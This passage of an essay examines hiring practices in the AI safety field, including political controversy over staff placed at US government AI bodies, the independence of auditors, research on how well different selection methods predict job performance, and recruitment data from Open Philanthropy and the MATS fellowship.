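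That July, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Raimondo asking for the names of everyone working at her department under programmes that let outside bodies lend staff (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he also wrote to other agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission. Citing a newspaper report, he claimed that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. He also named Christiano among officials with close ties to leading AI companies who might be receiving other companies' confidential data.

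Cruz feared that these people would impose burdensome rules that would protect established companies from new competitors. The critics of 2023 had feared that the fellows would distract Congress from rules that established companies disliked. Both sides took the same ties as proof of bias but disagreed about what the bias was.

In September 2024 Cruz questioned Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET and head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), Cruz wanted to know what part RAND had played in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI.

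Government documents later revealed a clearer case of hiring through an acquaintance. While working in the Biden White House, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, a senior colleague from CSET, to help with AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the documents show that Georgetown University paid Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, which undercuts the idea that a billionaire paid him.

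Buchanan became one of the main designers of restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and Anthropic also supported those restrictions. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule, that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared position doesn't show that the donor dictated it. Matheny presumably knew Buchanan's work well, which is the usual defence of hiring an old colleague, but an opponent of the chip restrictions could still reasonably ask who else Matheny had considered.

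### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

Accounts of why Burns left differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, The Washington Post reported that the White House had removed Burns after realising he used to work for Anthropic. That is compatible with the official's statement, which didn't explain the change of direction.

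Fall had a much more conventional background. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. He nonetheless resigned in July, three months after taking over, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation but gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took charge temporarily.

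Earlier that month the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies. NDTV noted that CAISI was not listed as a participant, although its job includes assessing cybersecurity risks. Having a director from outside the AI safety circle evidently wasn't enough to give the institute a secure place in government. But three months is a short trial, and Fall may have left for unrelated reasons.

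By November the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent director. It had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the institute's officials to report to it informally, according to ABC News. Some hoped that closer ties to the president would bring the institute more attention and money. Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Their doubts about the institute's independence came from its closeness to the president and had nothing to do with the AI safety network.

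### Hiring ties or a quarrel with one company

Burns's appointment seems to have ended more because of the administration's dispute with Anthropic, his former employer, than because of his ties to the wider AI safety field. He lost his job within days, during that dispute. Christiano was a prominent figure in the field and, as Transformer reported, was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, but he was still CAISI's head of safety in late 2025, most of a year after Trump returned to office. If outsiders objected to the AI safety circle as a whole, Christiano should have been in more danger than Burns. This is only one comparison, though, and Burns had the more visible job.

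The conflict continued after he left. NDTV reported that the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks in June, citing national security. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes much of the conflict to personalities. A White House official blamed Anthropic's inability to communicate effectively, while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Officials who disliked a company's leaders would probably have distrusted its former staff even if the company had hired them all through open rounds.

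Personal connections can still draw other people into one company's quarrel. In *Scoop*, Curi and Caputo (2026) describe a memo they obtained about effective altruism that was circulating in the White House in September. In it, a political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and counted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who built its network. The adviser also named Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and mentioned that her husband had once led a philanthropy concerned with AI safety. The adviser called these connections "The Anthropic knot."

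Dario Amodei has insisted he isn't a member of the movement, and his sister has said she doesn't identify with the term. The memo's author could still use family and funding ties to turn an argument with one company into an attack on the whole movement. Officials in Washington might then refuse to listen to somebody at an unrelated AI safety charity because a colleague used to work at Anthropic. An organisation with staff from many backgrounds would be harder to attack this way.

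Politics probably also accounts for much of the hostility. Curi and Caputo reported that the White House and its allies thought Anthropic had hired too many liberals and Democrats. They also described this White House as "Florida-heavy", so the president's staff seem to have a network of their own. But some critics of effective altruism are Democrats, including a donor who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous. The donor had invested in an AI company, so may have had a financial reason to oppose people who want to slow AI down.

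An experiment could separate these explanations better than more stories from Washington. Researchers could show congressional staff the same memo on AI testing and randomly vary whether they are told that the author was hired through a former colleague or won her job in an open competition. They could also vary her former employer and her organisation's funder. If winning a competition raised the share of readers who trusted the memo from 50% to 60%, about 390 readers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If naming Anthropic had a much larger effect, that would support the view that the quarrel with the company matters more than hiring.

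### Recruitment at the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has drawn on many of the same employers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. But British law requires the civil service to select people on merit through fair and open competition, with exceptions such as some temporary posts. An official asked how a former OpenAI employee got her job can usually point to an advert, a panel and a set of criteria, whereas people heard that a cabinet secretary had chosen Christiano.

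The British institute has also employed people willing to criticise the AI safety community in public. *Lessons from a Chimp* is one example of their criticism. This is some evidence that an institute can recruit from the field without adopting all its assumptions.

The hiring rules don't explain the whole difference between the two institutes. The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. The British government also hasn't had to decide whether to trust a former employee of a company it was fighting. A law requiring open competition may help an institute answer questions about favouritism, but it couldn't have stopped the White House from removing Burns over his previous job.

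### Why academics kept their distance

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought of research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics were reacting partly to the ideas, which would have sounded strange from anyone, but the field's publishing habits made it harder for them to change their minds.

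AI safety researchers often publish on LessWrong, an online forum where many of the field's early ideas developed. Krueger warned there that some of the forum's claims made established academics think its members were overconfident and ignorant. LessWrong's more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have gained "significant trust" from existing members, and moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. So a university researcher who is an expert on alignment may still need insiders to vouch for her before she can join the discussion.

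AI safety researchers have good reasons to avoid ordinary peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time when new models keep appearing. Reviewers work unpaid, and some have handed the job to ChatGPT. Mainstream machine-learning researchers also post papers online before review, but they usually submit them to a conference as well, where reviewers who don't know the researcher have to read them.

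When Krueger asked non-academic safety researchers why they didn't publish in academic venues, some said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and others said everyone was too busy. An employer could fix the first problem by hiring someone with a doctorate in machine learning. But an organisation that recruits only through its own circle may never come across such a person, or its staff may think her old-fashioned for wanting to write papers. In this case hiring probably does affect the field's standing, because it determines whether anyone on staff can present the work in a form other scientists will accept.

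Peer review wouldn't satisfy every academic critic. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, objected to leaving AI safety to technical experts. They thought no group of experts should decide alone which harms count or which values an AI system should follow. A narrow group can do careful research and still have no right to settle those questions for everyone else. In Suchman's terms, good methods may show that the group is useful without giving it moral legitimacy.

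Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that how the field defines itself also affects who works with whom and which experts get a say in public debates. Most AI safety researchers would probably agree that AI safety means reducing harm from AI, but in practice they often treat work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation as marginal or as belonging to another field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on these harms to work more closely with those who study catastrophes, and want politicians to hear from both.

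A single charity set up to prevent AI catastrophes needn't hire a privacy scholar, just as a cancer charity needn't fund work on heart disease. This defence of narrow hiring is weaker when a government asks "the AI safety community" for advice on AI policy and hears only from people who study one kind of harm. In that case, consulting a wider range of people would help more than changing how any one charity recruits.

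Academics have since become much more interested. Saphra called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no trouble attracting students to it. The field kept hiring through acquaintances during those years, so the main reason for the change seems to be that powerful AI now sounds plausible to many more people. Network-based hiring may have delayed acceptance but evidently didn't prevent it. Some distrust remains, and AI safety researchers outside universities can't count on the confidence that most Americans have in scientists.

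### Who counts as an independent auditor

Suspicion about personal ties matters more once a law or policy calls for independent checks. Illinois requires audits of AI developers, so somebody has to decide who is independent enough to audit them. In September 2026 leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. ABC News reported that the administration still hadn't explained, more than a month later, how it would monitor the companies.

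Financial auditing has long had rules about people who move between a company and its auditor. In the United States, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. Someone who leaves a company to join its auditor can't help audit the years she worked there. Under these rules, a recent job is a reason for doubt, however honest the person is.

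Similar rules could disqualify many experts in a field as small as AI safety. Suppose 60 people can audit an advanced AI model, and 36 of them have left one of six AI companies in the past two years, six from each. If a rule bars these people only from auditing their former employer, each company still has 54 possible auditors. If the rule excludes recent staff of any AI company, 24 remain. The stricter rule would address Cruz's worry about officials who see a rival's secrets, and the risk that a former OpenAI employee would judge Anthropic too harshly, but it would also exclude most of the people who know how these models work.

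Funding creates ties that employment rules don't cover. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. But the charity now gains if Anthropic's value rises, so an auditor of Anthropic who depended on a grant from the charity would still have a funder with an interest in the audit's result.

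An auditor could satisfy every rule about money and past employment and still have hired all its staff through friends in AI safety. A company that failed the audit might claim that the auditors had wanted to slow AI down from the start, and if it passed, sceptics might say the auditors had been too easy on their friends. Publishing how it chose its staff would help the auditor answer both charges. Hiring some people from other fields would also give it staff with less reason to favour or oppose the company.

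## Other ways to screen, and how they compare

The main alternatives to relying on acquaintances are work tests, structured interviews (where every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale), paid trials, and research fellowships such as MATS, which employers can treat as long trials.

### What predicts performance

Psychologists rate a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. This is the same r as in the comparison of five acquaintances with 200 applicants. For more than 20 years, researchers relied on estimates that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated them and found that most were too high. The last column shows the range of validity across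 settings, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
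| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

The two sets of estimates differ mainly because of a statistical correction. Researchers can usually measure performance only among people who got the job. If an employer hired only high scorers, their scores will be bunched together, and the test will seem to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants. Let r be the correlation among staff and u the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of staff's scores. The standard correction is

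corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1)).

If r is 0.25 and u is 1.5, the corrected figure is 0.36. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that about 80% of studies tested existing staff who had been hired by some other method, so the scores were hardly bunched. Earlier researchers had taken u from the other 20% of studies and applied it to all the studies.

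Three other psychologists, Oh, Le and Roth, replied that bunching can matter among existing staff too. Sackett and colleagues agreed, but said it does so only when the new test correlates above 0.70 with the old selection method and the employer hired no more than the top 10% of applicants. They think this combination is too rare to affect the averages. This dispute barely affects the choice between a structured interview and a chat, since the structured interview scores higher in both sets of figures.

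Employers can also combine methods. If a work test and a structured interview have the validities in the table, and their scores correlate at 0.3, the best weighting of the two has a validity of about 0.47. That is higher than the 0.4 assumed earlier for an open round, but the employer has to give every candidate both the test and the interview to get the full benefit.

The 2022 estimates don't cover references. Schmidt and Hunter put reference checks at 0.26 and ratings by a person's own co-workers at 0.49, and these figures may also be too high. The gap fits the biosecurity recruiter's preference for recommendations from people who had worked with a candidate. But even 0.49 is well below the 0.7 assumed earlier for first-hand knowledge, so 0.7 probably overstates how well the director can judge acquaintances.

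Employers may also ignore informative references. In teacher hiring, researchers found that referees' ratings predicted later job performance, but found no sign that giving hiring managers the ratings changed their decisions.

### Commitment, secrets and judgment

These validity figures are for overall job performance, but an AI safety employer also wants to know about a candidate's mission alignment, discretion and judgment. A work test can reveal some judgment if the candidate has to make a decision, such as which of three projects to fund, and explain it. In a structured interview, the employer can assess mission alignment by asking what the candidate has given up to work on AI risk and then checking the answer. Neither method reveals much about discretion.

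Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do for a short time when someone is watching, from typical performance over a longer period. Work tests and short trials mostly measure maximum performance. A former colleague has seen the candidate's typical performance, which is an advantage over every other method in the next table except perhaps a long trial.

| Method | What it shows best | Cost to employer | Cost to candidate | Whom it tends to exclude |
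|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work test | Skill, some judgment | Designing and grading it | A few hours | People with little free time or no training in the task |
| Structured interview | Judgment, some mission alignment | Two interviewers' time | An hour or two | People who explain themselves badly |
| Paid trial | Judgment, some discretion | Salary and supervision | Weeks away from other work | People who can't leave a job or get a visa |
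| Research fellowship | Judgment, mission alignment | Little, if donors pay | Ten weeks or more, often in another city | Many mid-career people and parents |
| Former colleague's account | All three, if they worked closely | A few calls | Almost nothing | People with no tie to the field |

An open hiring round can take much more of the candidates' time than the employer's. As a rough example, suppose 200 people each spend an hour applying, 60 take a three-hour work test and 12 have a one-hour interview. The candidates spend nearly 400 hours in total. If the employer spends three minutes on each application, 45 minutes on each test and three hours of staff time on each interview, its total is about 90 hours. An employer that doesn't pay candidates will therefore tend to ask for too much of their time. One applicant for jobs in EA and AI risk reported 15 applications, seven interviews and 14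 hours of work tests, ending with no offer and no feedback.

Tests can also screen out more people from some groups than from others. On average, white Americans score about 0.67 standard deviations above Black Americans on work tests, but only 0.23 above them in structured interviews. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a cutoff that passes 10% of white candidates would pass about 3% of Black candidates on the work test and 7% in the interview. An employer who wants a wider range of staff therefore has a reason not to rely on a work test alone.

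### Open Philanthropy's search for research analysts

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy advertised for generalist research analysts. Muehlhauser, in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, described the process, which was unusually thorough:

1. Staff screened CVs.
2. Candidates did three work tests at home, for pay, and staff graded at least some of them without seeing names.
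3. Those who did well had an interview, usually by video or phone.
4. The foundation invited 17 people to a three-month trial in its office, with a salary and health insurance, and three months' severance for anyone it turned down.

Twelve people did the trial and four of them got jobs. A fifth person got a job without a trial because they did outstandingly well on the work tests. Muehlhauser doesn't give the total number of applicants, but more than a hundred had very strong CVs and seemed to share the foundation's mission.

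The trials alone took 36 person-months, or nine for each person hired from them, though the trialists did some useful work. The foundation usually couldn't tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new, so staff had no finished examples to show people and weren't sure what good work looked like. This is strong evidence that some AI safety jobs will be hard to screen for with any quick method, including two conversations with an old colleague.

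The work tests had problems too. Tests borrowed from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had refined them over years, seemed fair but less relevant. A new test based on evaluating a grant was more relevant but may have rewarded people who already knew certain ideas, so an employer could favour its own circle even when grading without names.

Of the 58 people who did best on the work tests, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in the foundation's existing networks, and none came from its messages to strangers. A defender of network-based hiring can fairly say that staff found these people through the network and then confirmed their ability with tests. But the figures don't show that connected applicants were better. If 90% of all applicants came through the same networks, connected applicants were no more likely than others to do well.

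Personal encouragement probably mattered more than the advert. Muehlhauser thought there was at least a 25% chance that three of the five people hired would not have applied without that encouragement. Capable people apparently rule themselves out, so an open round that relies on adverts will miss some of them.

Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, which is reassuring, but the figure leaves out people who read about a three-month trial and never applied. About 40% of applicants needed a visa to work in the United States, compared with 30% of the 58 best performers. At the time, the foundation had trouble getting visas even for promising applicants.

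### MATS as a long trial

Most small organisations can't afford to pay 12 people for three months to fill five jobs. A fellowship spreads that cost across the field. For its ten-week autumn 2026 programme, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing budget alone come to about $30,000 per fellow. Donors pay most of the cost, and an employer who later hires the fellow gets a detailed reference from the fellow's mentor.

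The fullest record of a recent selection round in AI safety comes from an unsigned analysis of MATS data, published outside MATS's website. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7%) got offers. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, had put the rate at about 15% in an earlier comment. An AI model checked the applications, then scored the applicants who passed for research, technical and soft skills. These scores eliminated about 60% of them. The mentors received 804 applicants and ranked 189. Another page of the analysis gives 1,059 as the number who reached the mentors, so these counts aren't exact.

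MATS says the general application takes one to two hours. At that rate, applicants together spent 17 to 35 hours on the form for every offer made, not counting any coding tests, work tests or interviews.

The application data predicted fellows' performance only moderately. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that the data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three earlier cohorts (correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51). Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, and with 60 fellows, eight useless measures would explain about 14% of the variation by chance.

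A standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. MATS (2026) therefore recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, which goes a little beyond the evidence. Applicants who got in despite poor coding scores probably had other strengths, such as excellent research records. The test can therefore look useless among those admitted even if it would have predicted performance among all applicants.

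### Opening the field or moving the gate

MATS can open the field because an outsider can apply with a form and leave with a reference from someone employers trust. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, including technical researchers who have never worked on machine learning. About 100 mentors choose fellows, and their rankings agree only weakly with the central score, so if one mentor misjudges an applicant, another may still choose them. But an applicant whom the central score wrongly screens out never reaches any mentor.

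But some of the field's usual signals also help people get into MATS. Applicants could name up to two referees, and MATS found that referees from AI safety organisations were most strongly associated with selection. In the one cohort with data on both referees and mentor ratings, having such a referee predicted slightly better ratings, but other parts of the application already accounted for most of that difference. So MATS, which is supposed to help people without known referees, seems to share employers' preference for them.

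MATS also measures mission alignment in a way that could exclude independent thinkers. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matches a reference ranking. Someone deeply worried about AI who thinks the field has its priorities wrong would get a low score. MATS calls the score an effective screen because it predicts whom mentors choose, but mentors may be choosing people who agree with them.

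Alumni outcomes are good but hard to interpret. MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded start-ups in those areas. Many of these people were able and committed enough to have entered the field anyway. In MATS's voluntary 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Fellows therefore seem to gain access as well as training.

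On this evidence, MATS opens the field to some early-career researchers who can spare ten weeks, but for others it moves the screening from the employer to the fellowship. It does less for a head of operations with 15 years' experience and two children at school. MATS could show how open it is by publishing admission rates for applicants with no AI safety referee and no earlier place on a similar programme, since it already asks applicants about both.

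Employers disagree about how long trials should be. Some told MATS Research that three months is too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which they thought would let them screen four or five times as many people. Open Philanthropy's experience suggests four weeks is too short for loosely defined work, though it may be enough to test whether an engineer can navigate a large codebase.

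### When anyone can write a good application

Economists have long thought that a good cover letter is useful partly because it takes effort. Able candidates find it easier to tailor a letter to the job, so they are more likely to do it, and an employer can learn something from the letter without believing every word. AI models now let almost anyone produce a tailored letter in seconds.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured this effect on coding jobs at Freelancer.com. Before AI writing tools became common, an application one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailored applications also predicted who would finish the job successfully. After the tools spread, employers cared much less about tailoring, and it no longer predicted success.

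Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no information in the applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert didn't observe this change in real hiring, and the result depends partly on able workers charging more on that platform. The simulated employers were no worse off overall, because they paid lower wages. Lower wages wouldn't make up for a worse hire at an AI safety charity looking for a research manager, since a poor manager could waste several researchers' time.

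Employers who can't learn much from applications look for evidence that is harder to fake. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website after it gave some workers a tool that writes applications with one click. The correlation between tailored letters and employer replies fell by 52%, while the correlation between workers' reputation scores and replies rose by 22%. The fall for tailored letters was larger among employers with recent hiring experience. Cui and colleagues warn that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers.

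AI safety has no star ratings, so employers rely on a known referee, a known programme or a friend's recommendation. Evidence can be hard to fake without being very informative. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability. A recommendation from a friend of a friend may not be much more informative.

The director could also put less weight on the written application and more on live interviews or supervised tests. Unsupervised tests have the same problem as cover letters. About 394 applicants took a MATS test of research taste, the ability to pick promising projects, and some were labeled "Cheated" for misusing AI tools. Those applicants tended to score well, but mentors rarely ranked them. Applicants whose materials seemed to be written by AI also did worse, although MATS had no clear policy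 on AI use. An employer should either ban AI tools and supervise the test, or allow them for everyone and grade what candidates add.

### Mixed designs

The simplest way to combine a network with an open round is to let referrals add candidates but not remove them. Anyone a colleague recommends can take the work test but must pass it like everyone else. Open Philanthropy did roughly this in 2018 when it encouraged people to apply and graded their tests blind, but it had no comparison group.

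MATS has come closer to testing the general idea of a second way in. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that MATS advanced 14 applicants who had missed the central cut-off but done very well on the coding test. Mentors ranked five of them and none of the 14 weakest applicants who had made the cut-off. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The result shows that a second route can find applicants mentors will rank, but it doesn't show that friends' recommendations would find the same people, because this route used a test score rather than a referral.

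Another 14 applicants had failed the central screen but trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs his own selection process. Eight of them got a ranking, mostly from that process. Nanda may have known things about them that the application didn't show, or he may have favoured people he had trained. To help settle this, a mentor who didn't know them could rate their later work.

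Employers should make an exception to the rule against removing candidates when a job involves dangerous information. As in the leak example, a warning can be worth acting on even if such warnings are often wrong. The person giving it should have to say what they saw, and the candidate should get a chance to respond if that wouldn't reveal who gave the warning.

Employers already grade work without names, but nobody seems to have tested how much this changes who gets hired in AI safety. It works best for short tests with a standard answer format. It works less well for research ideas, because a grader in a small specialism may recognise a candidate's idea from the first paragraph. Blind grading also can't change who applies. Open Philanthropy used it and contacted people from underrepresented groups, but its applicant pool was still less diverse than it wanted.

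An easier reform is to make referrers state how they know the candidate. A form could ask whether they have worked together, for how long, and what the referrer saw the candidate do. The oDesk and Spanish studies support collecting this information, but the form itself is only a proposal. MATS Research reports a similar suggestion, that every fellow should leave with a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. But a single overall impression explains 60–70% of the variation in MATS's existing ratings, so an employer may get four scores that all reflect how much the evaluator liked the fellow.

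One effective altruism organisation's application form shows how a referral can help an applicant too much. Applicants who named a referrer saw a message that the rest of the form was optional because of the referral. The rest seems to have been optional for everyone, but applicants without a referrer didn't see that message. Defenders replied that the referral only affected the first stage, but an employer with 200 applications rejects most people at that stage.

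Outside assessors would deal with favouritism more directly. Two organisations could grade each other's work tests, or an AI safety charity could ask a hospital's head of operations to interview the finalists for its own operations job. The Spanish lottery supports the idea, but no AI safety employer appears to have tested it. The head of operations would know little about AI risk, so she should judge operations skills and leave mission alignment to somebody else.

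The last design responds to the lemons effect, in which rejected referrals lower employers' opinion of everyone in the open pool. An employer could treat applicants who never had a referral separately from those another employer had turned down. This is only a proposal, and it would be hard to carry out because employers don't know about each other's rejections and applicants have good reason not to mention them. Rejection also may not be a bad sign. About a quarter of applicants for MATS's summer 2026 programme had applied before, and MATS found that they did better than first-time applicants, perhaps because people who had come close were more likely to try again.

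An employer could instead reserve some work-test places for unreferred applicants it would otherwise reject on their CVs, and choose among them by lot. If it had 60 places, it could reserve 15, and grading those tests would take about 11 hours. If several of the 15 outscored people with familiar names on their CVs, the employer would have direct evidence that its CV screen was rejecting strong applicants.
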